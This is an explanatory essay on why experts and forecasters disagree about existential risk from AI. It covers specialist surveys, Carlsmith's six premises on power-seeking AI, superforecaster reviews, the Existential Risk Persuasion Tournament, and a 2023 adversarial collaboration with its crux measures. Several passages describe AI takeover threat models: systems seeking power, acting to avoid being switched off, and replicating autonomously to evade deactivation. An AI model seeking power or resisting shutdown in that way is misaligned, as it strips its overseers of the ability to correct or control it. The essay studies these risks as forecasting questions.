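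Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. If the skeptics had been skeptical mainly because they didn't know his argument, reading it should have raised their concern more than reading an article that didn't contain it.

Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. A reading of less than five minutes is also a weak treatment. Field takes the result as evidence that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them, which fits poorly with his suggestion that unfamiliarity is the main problem.

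In their comments, some readers disagreed in ways that more explanation wouldn't resolve. One followed the reasoning but thought it was bad, objecting that the reading relied on naive extrapolation from a graph and that, by the same logic, engineers would one day build impossibly small transistors.

### How much specialists disagree

If misunderstanding caused most of the dispute, people who know the argument well should give fairly similar estimates of the risk. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Rob Bensinger, 2021) reports the views of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent the survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and other organizations. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the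 people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The answers he quotes range from 2% to 96%.

The person who said 2% also put the chance that humans will achieve AGI at about 94%. So the low estimate must come from doubt about a later premise, not about whether anyone will build such systems.

Part of the spread in answers came from different readings of the question. One respondent answered 50% but said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but said a literal reading would lower it to 38%.

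Estimates also varied by workplace. The five respondents who named MIRI as their affiliation averaged 80%, while those at the other named organizations averaged about 28%. Perhaps MIRI hires people who are already pessimistic, or colleagues persuade one another. Either way, people who know the argument equally well can give very different estimates depending on where they work.

Bensinger had also overestimated how many safety researchers would put the probability of an existential catastrophe from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of those at five leading organizations would, but on the closest question in his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations (58%) did. He thought that opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also that he should have hedged more.

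A survey of 75 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 had found a median estimate of only 10% and a mean of 23%, even though the question covered existential catastrophe from any use of AI, including misuse. Only one respondent named MIRI. The answers were also multiple-choice, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low estimates seem more normal.

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the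 future bad. Others counted disempowerment only if human values also lost their influence, so here too some of the spread comes from different definitions.

The attendees agreed much more closely about when AGI would arrive. Half of them put the year by which it has an even chance of arriving between 2031 and 2036, and nobody put it later than 2045. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement about risk must therefore be about what happens once AGI exists.

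That disagreement need not be extreme at any one step. If two attendees are both certain that somebody will build AGI this century, only the three premises about mismatch, correction and permanence remain. If one attendee gives each of these 52% and the other gives each 79%, their overall estimates are 14% and 49%.

The attendees' average is a poor guide to what a newcomer would believe after learning the argument. Most people who study the argument and reject it move on to other work, and are unlikely to be invited to a summit on existential security. One critic of the survey complained that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a set of ideas. This selection raises the average and probably narrows the spread, because it leaves out informed people who put the risk near zero. Even so, the middle half of the answers spans 36 percentage points. The attendees' median is only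 15 points above the 10% median that AI Impacts found among machine-learning researchers in December 2024, though AI Impacts asked a slightly different question.

### Where specialists part ways

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The most common answer was that a misaligned system would seize control because this would help it reach its goals. Seven people accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight can't be counted as rejecting it, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone. He notes that everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and that nobody from MIRI was available.

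Some of the 17 feared a catastrophe that doesn't depend on an AI system seizing power. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't reliably follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in institutions such as banks and courts, and that the economy might never recover. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. A survey that asked them only for the probability of existential catastrophe from AI would have counted these fears as support for the risk argument.

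Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, disputed the premise about mismatched objectives. He said AI had not turned out like the literal genie who misinterprets every wish. People can ask a language model for a small program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. He thought an AI might still take over, but only because a human had told it to.

A defender of the argument could reply that understanding a request is different from having it as an objective, and that a system writing a small program has little reason to resist anyone. Turner's evidence came from the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, which mostly did short tasks. He and the defender can both state the premise correctly, but they disagree about how well a system's good behavior on small tasks predicts the behavior of a more capable system with a long task and the means to protect itself.

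## Forecasts of the argument's premises and the 2022 persuasion tournament

Turner and the defender know which premise they disagree about. Researchers who asked them only for the probability of catastrophe would not learn this. Suppose Mei and Tom both answer 1%. Mei doubts that anyone will build such systems this century, while Tom expects them soon but thinks engineers will catch their faults. A sudden advance in AI should worry Mei but barely affect Tom. Good evidence that systems can deceive their overseers should worry Tom but barely affect Mei. To find differences like this, researchers have to ask for a probability at each step of the argument.

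### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. He considers only catastrophes before 2070, and only those involving systems with three properties. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make plans to reach objectives, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

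1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
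6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise means that he thinks AI would probably do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 if the first three premises hold. His probability for all four together is 13.5%.

Several of the objections that Gates heard appear in Carlsmith's report as reasons for lower probabilities. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, which lowers his probability for the third premise. He also expects a good number of smaller failures to serve as warnings, which lowers his probability for the fourth. He weighs these against competition between developers, some of whom he expects to be careless, and his pessimism about international coordination. Someone who says "developers will test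 their systems" may therefore accept the same considerations as Carlsmith but give testing more weight.

Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

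### What superforecasters made of the premises

Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasting by superforecasters, later asked some of them to review the report and estimate the same six probabilities. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, first worked alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could revise one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

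| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, median | Superforecasters, May 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
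| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three they multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people will be able to build such systems, want to build them and find them hard to align. They thought the later steps much less likely than he did, and disagreed with him most about whether a very costly failure would grow into a permanent loss of control.

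The superforecasters' median for the third premise was higher than Carlsmith's, which would be surprising if most of them had failed to grasp the alignment problem or instrumental incentives. Their doubts are about correction and permanence, two of the premises that Russell's statement leaves out. Carlsmith himself stresses the gap between the fourth premise and the fifth, since a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. A reader can accept his argument through the fourth premise and still expect governments to get the situation under control.

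Carlsmith considers the sixth premise, unlike the others, largely a question of ethics. Two people could fully agree on how AI systems will affect humanity's position and still disagree about whether the resulting world would be bad. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from about 0.2% to 0.5%, so disagreement over it explains only a little of the gap.

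Some of the superforecasters may also have misunderstood the questions. One gave 15% for the fifth premise and 10% for the sixth, but put the overall probability at 15%. Even if the first four premises were certain, the overall probability could not exceed 1.5% (0.15 × 0.10). Another gave 5% and 6% for the last two premises and 5% overall, though those answers allow at most 0.3%. Both may have answered the later questions without assuming the earlier premises. If so, their low numbers reflect doubt about the whole scenario rather than confidence that people would recover from a trillion-dollar failure.

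The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it does, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% is well above their 1% for such a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, partly because it assumes AGI and partly because it covers another 130 years.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written reviews hadn't moved him much, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would see less risk than he did. He also suspected that much of the disagreement came from people weighing familiar considerations differently. Such differences are harder to argue over than a consideration someone has missed, and they may never appear as a distinct objection in a review.

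### Whether multiplying makes the total too low

Splitting an argument into steps can distort the estimated probability of its conclusion. People are often reluctant to say 98%, even about something they find nearly certain. Six premises at 98% each give a product of 89%, but if people cautiously put each at 90%, the product falls to 53%. More premises would lower it further.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. When estimating the fifth, they are supposed to assume that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and that earlier warnings were not enough. A world where that has happened is probably bad at controlling AI, so total failure should be more likely there than it seems from today's world. A forecaster who keeps picturing the present will give too low a number. Critics call the combined effect the multiple-stage fallacy.

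The difference was large for Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed the report earlier. His six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. Some of this gap may come from the bias he was worried about, and some from catastrophes that don't require all six premises. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even though nobody has a strong incentive to. Carlsmith accepts that multiplying his probabilities leaves such cases out and would add a percentage point or two for them.

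Carlsmith's main reply is that using fewer premises has its own bias, because if the catastrophe does depend on six separate things happening, a forecaster who estimates it in one go may overlook several of them. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and had tried to make his numbers consistent.

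Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly whether multiplying gave them a different answer from estimating the total. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%. A gap like this can appear even when each person's overall estimate equals the product of their own answers. Suppose three people rate two premises, and their answers are 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

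Eli Lifland, another forecaster, raises a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith treats safety as the default and asks what must go wrong, when it might be better to ask what must go right to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares of MIRI had made a similar point. If four things each have to go right and each has an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, humanity succeeds only 41% of the time. Assigning a cautious 80% to each step can therefore make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which outcome requires all the steps. Carlsmith's report includes a version in positive terms, but it only negates his own premises, so it doesn't answer Lifland's objection. Whether to list dangers or achievements depends on whether catastrophe or safety is the normal outcome of building such systems,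 which is close to the question in dispute.

### How the persuasion tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The figures for the two groups are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. About 30 AI experts also answered them. The other experts specialized in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general.

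The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked with a team, and later exchanged arguments with members of the other group. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good rationales to encourage participants to explain their forecasts.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. A participant who thought the risk was 10% but expected the superforecasters' median to be 0.5% could enter both numbers and earn a good score if the second was accurate. She could state her own view openly and had a reason to find out what the superforecasters believed, but she didn't need to understand why they believed it to earn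 the reward.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
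| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither of the tournament's outcomes matches Carlsmith's. If AI systems permanently took control but left most people alive, this would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe under his report's definition, but it would not meet the tournament's definition of either outcome.

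In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute reports that the median expert across all fields gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

Hadshar reports that both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid these dangers. A superforecaster with a 0.4% estimate could still favor AI, because the median superforecaster thought extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons.

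### Little convergence

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. When it contacted some of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they mostly kept their estimates.

Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A misunderstanding of instrumental incentives would affect only the AI forecasts, so part of the dispute seems to come from a more general difference in how fragile people think the world is, or in how willing they are to give large probabilities to unprecedented events.

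People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the five AI experts who scored in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, though five experts are too few to support a strong conclusion. The pattern could mean that people who understand both sides end up less worried, but Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts together.

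### The reasons they gave

Many arguments in the team rationales were about timelines. Skeptical participants argued that making existing systems bigger might stop improving them, and that people had a poor record of predicting advanced AI. Others pointed to recent progress, which had been faster than forecasters expected.

To find out how much of the gap came from timelines, the institute ran a survey after the tournament that asked people to assume AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', but with AGI assumed and the longer horizon, it was a little over twice as high.

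This result is hard to interpret because the two questions were worded differently. The original was about extinction caused by AI, but the later one, as Hadshar quotes it, asks only for the probability of "human extinction", which read literally includes extinction from nuclear war or disease. The new medians for 2100 are the same as the earlier medians for extinction from all causes, which superforecasters and experts from all fields gave without assuming AGI. Part of the apparent effect of AGI may therefore come from the broader question.

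In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander discusses base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. The two groups nearly agreed on global warming, where there are good records and models. There is no record of encounters with machines more capable than people, so forecasters have to choose a comparison. Some skeptics compared AI with the internet, which had affected economic growth less than its enthusiasts predicted, or pointed to 75 years of exaggerated promises about AI. A worried forecaster might instead compare AI with the arrival of humans among other animals. The skeptic and the worried forecaster can both fully understand the risk argument and still choose different comparisons.

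Skeptical participants also argued in their rationales that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in very remote places. This is a good reason for a low extinction forecast, even for someone who accepts every premise about objectives and incentives. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could permanently disempower people, because a system could do that without reaching those remote places.

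One skeptical argument was that AI systems won't have ill intent. This misreads the risk argument, since the hospital planner cut the bedside hours without any ill intent. Another was that an AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Anyone who says this accepts that the system will seek resources, and disagrees about where it will look for them. The teams that expected more danger wrote that an AI might act first to prevent people from switching it off, or use up resources that people need to survive. These are fair statements of instrumental incentives. At least some participants on each side therefore understood this step, though we can't tell from a team's summary how many of its members did.

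Participants also had reasons to discount the other side's judgment. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so a skeptic could suspect that the experts had chosen their field because they were already worried. Carlsmith says something similar about himself and the friends and colleagues he discusses AI risk with. A worried expert could reply that superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-range questions about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups' short-range forecasts about equally accurate overall, so those forecasts don't settle whose judgment to trust.

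### How well the participants argued

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, described the tournament in an account that Alexander quotes. The organizers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have liked to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

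Many superforecasters told McCluskey, in effect, that they had heard such promises about AI before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He admits that he hadn't prepared a case, because he had half forgotten that intelligent people thought recent progress was mostly hype. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. After that, this person thought, at least for a while, that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that he had other doubts that also came from lacking a relevant idea, but they never got to them.

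Another participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, disputed his remark that the superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in some depth. This person wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their group. Other participants recalled losing motivation over the months. By the time the experts and superforecasters could talk to each other, many were tired, and the organizers no longer required them to post. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, which removed many of the people best placed to explain the AI argument.

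These are the recollections of a few people who chose to write about the tournament, and other groups may have argued more. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which also suggests that low effort wasn't the only reason. But someone could be very active by writing about pandemics and nuclear war, and barely read the case for worrying about AI.

Alexander calls the dispute "a real, strong disagreement", yet he also doubts that many participants had time to absorb the AI arguments. If he is right to doubt this, the tournament can't establish that the disagreement is real. He was unimpressed by the skeptics' reasons as McCluskey reported them, but still lowered his own estimate of extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% out of respect for the forecasters' record. People can evidently move towards the other side without being persuaded by its arguments, so even if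 the tournament had ended in agreement, it might not have shown that anyone had been confused.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up study dealt only with AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side changed its views substantially in that study either.

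## Skeptical and concerned forecasters in an adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues planned the 2023 follow-up partly to find out whether the tournament's forecasters had rejected the case for AI risk or had never fully understood it. They limited the study to AI, paid participants by the hour and gave each side opponents who could argue the opposing view. If the two sides disagreed because of a misunderstanding, eight weeks of this should have brought their views closer. The figures below come from the 2024 report; a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

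### How the eight weeks worked

The skeptics had all taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and gave reasons that impressed the researchers or other participants. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people who would probably put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. In addition to people recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, they considered AI safety researchers and generalists at organizations such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. The report gives each participant an alias, starting with a letter from A to K for the skeptics and from P to Z for the concerned participants.

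Before the project began, the researchers asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The concerned group had no equivalent introduction to the skeptics' arguments. The study therefore did more to correct misunderstandings among the skeptics than among the concerned group.

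Both groups wrote on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants each spent 25 to 100 hours, with a median of 80 for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group.

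### How far the estimates moved

The table shows each group's estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical group, start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptical group, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

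Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but this does not mean the debate closed a fifth of the disagreement.

GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave society's response as the reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another of these three had changed mainly after thinking harder about regulation, which the skeptics had pressed, so the debate may have contributed. Among the remaining three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a less severe AI takeover,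 and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so the effect of the arguments is as hard to isolate as it was in Gates's interviews.

Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had also run new studies with their opponents. The AI forecasters couldn't test extinction by 2100 with an experiment, so they relied only on arguments and the news.

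### Whether each side understood the other

In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments for each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers, then compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

| Argument | Listed by its own side | Listed by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk** | | |
| Many separate things must go wrong by 2100 | Yes | Yes |
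| Killing everyone is very hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case is theoretical, with little real-world evidence | Yes | Yes |
| People will probably keep AI under control | Yes | Yes |
| There is little reason to think AI will want to harm people | Yes | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| **For higher risk** | | |
| Many separate things must go right for people to survive | Yes | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | Yes | Yes |
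| Progress is fast | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental incentives are likely | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment is hard | Yes | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful technology that nobody understands is risky in itself | No | Yes |

The skeptics listed instrumental incentives, the concept that Field suspected skeptical researchers didn't know. One of them, Blake, wrote that his own side had given no convincing reason why these incentives "shouldn't be an existential concern". This is good evidence that at least some skeptics understood the argument and still put the risk far below 1%.

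A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right, though the report quotes only one concerned participant who gave this argument in the survey. The concerned group's summary also left out the questions of whether AI would want to harm people and how long everything would take. Timing turned out to be one of the main disagreements. But Quentin, a concerned participant, called the delay in fitting AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting point, so participants may have noticed arguments that are missing from the grouped list.

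A group can also produce a good list even if some of its members couldn't explain the items on it. Claire, a skeptic, wrote that AI was as likely to become benevolent as malevolent, which suggests she saw the danger as a matter of malice. Flint asked why anyone should assume relentless hostility, but he knew the version of the argument that needs no malice. He also mentioned an AI so mindless that it destroys nearly everything for its atoms. Gus called extinction a "sentience risk", then added that one might just call it independent agency. Any of the three could sound confused in a single quotation, but only Claire's remark is hard to reconcile with the argument.

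Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them or had their facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would have outside judges read individual summaries and guess which side wrote each one.

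### Measuring a crux

The researchers also considered whether the two groups disagreed about the risk because they expected different things to happen over the next few years. If so, they should largely agree once they know what has happened. Researchers and participants came up with about 250 questions that might be cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. Nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030.

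For each question, a forecaster gave the probability c that the answer would be yes, and the probability p₁ of an existential catastrophe if it was. Together with the forecaster's overall estimate p, these determine the estimate if the answer is no:

p₀ = (p − c·p₁) / (1 − c).

Value of information (VOI) measures how much learning the answer would change one person's estimate, on average. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The distance between a new estimate q and an old estimate p is

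D(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when the estimate stays the same. VOI weights the distance for each answer by the probability of that answer:

VOI = c·D(p₁, p) + (1 − c)·D(p₀, p).

The report gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7%. The formula gives 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

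That number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the maximum VOI any question could have for Alice, which is the VOI of a question that would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, the maximum is 0.217, and Alice's crux is worth about 2% of that. The division matters for the skeptics because someone who is already almost certain has very little left to learn. The maximum is only 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%, compared with 0.24 for a person at 25%.

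Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people, on average. The gap between estimates a and b is the distance in both directions:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a).

If a₁ and b₁ are the two people's estimates after a yes, and a₀ and b₀ their estimates after a no, then

VOD = J(a, b) − [w·J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w)·J(a₀, b₀)].

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. The researchers convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean and convert the result back to a probability. A positive VOD means the two people should disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative VOD means they should disagree more. These formulas reproduce the report's worked examples.

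Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. The boom would be an ideal crux for them. They disagree about the risk only because the first gives the boom a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. In 2030 they would learn whether it had happened, and almost all of their disagreement about the risk would disappear.

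### The crux about autonomous replication

The best crux in the study was far from this ideal. It concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can work out effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". These are close to the behaviors that instrumental incentives would produce.

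The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. If it happened, the skeptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's would stay at 25%. If it didn't happen, the skeptics' median would stay at 0.1% and the concerned group's would fall to about 22.8%.

The concerned group's median stays at 25% if the answer is yes, because its members disagreed about what a yes answer would mean. Xander would become more worried, because powerful AI would be coming sooner than he had thought. Zoe would become a little less worried, because evaluators would have proved good enough to catch the problem by 2030. James, a skeptic, gave several reasons why a yes answer need not lead to disaster, including that the abilities might exist only in a weak form, that the system might harm nobody, and that the finding would probably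 make people work harder on safety.

The report follows one pair through the calculation, the skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate of the risk | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap on the logarithmic measure J | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

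Blake gives the crux a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which combine to about 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. Using the report's unrounded figures, this is 5.35% smaller than the present gap of 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the reduction as about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, which is 5.35% of the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives a slightly smaller reduction of about 1.0 point.

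Even this narrowing depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. By Yael's own figures, her estimate of the risk will on average stay at 22.9% (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4), because a consistent forecaster's expected future estimate equals their current one. The expected gap shrinks because the calculation uses a 22.2% probability for the crux instead of her 31.5%, which gives more weight than she does to the outcome that would reassure her.

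The medians also show that the groups' different forecasts of this event account for little of the gap. Suppose the median skeptic adopted the concerned group's 25% for the crux but kept the same estimates of the risk with and without it. The skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would then be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. That is three times the original estimate but still far below the concerned group's 25%.

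This was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions of the question. It would reduce disagreement much more for some pairs than for Blake and Yael, including by about 23% for Flint and Riley. It would make no difference to the disagreement between other pairs, and would increase it for a few.

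### What would change each group's mind

The other cruxes show why most evidence that would persuade one group would do little to persuade the other. The table gives each group's median estimates for six of them. The medians often come from different people, so they can't always be combined in the formulas above.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes, if no | Skeptics' risk estimate: if yes, if no |
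|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
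| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

Many skeptics relied heavily on the difficulty of killing everyone, so it makes sense that a new lethal technology would worry them. It would not change the concerned group's median, presumably because they already expected a very capable AI to find a way to kill everyone. A theoretical solution to alignment would greatly reassure the concerned group but would not reassure the skeptics, because the theoretical problem had never worried them.

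Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would push people further apart. Riley, who puts the risk at 30%, would go down to 15% if the researchers became less worried and up to about 34% if they didn't. Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. On the study's measure, the expected gap between them grows by about 10%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question said the answer wouldn't affect their estimate.

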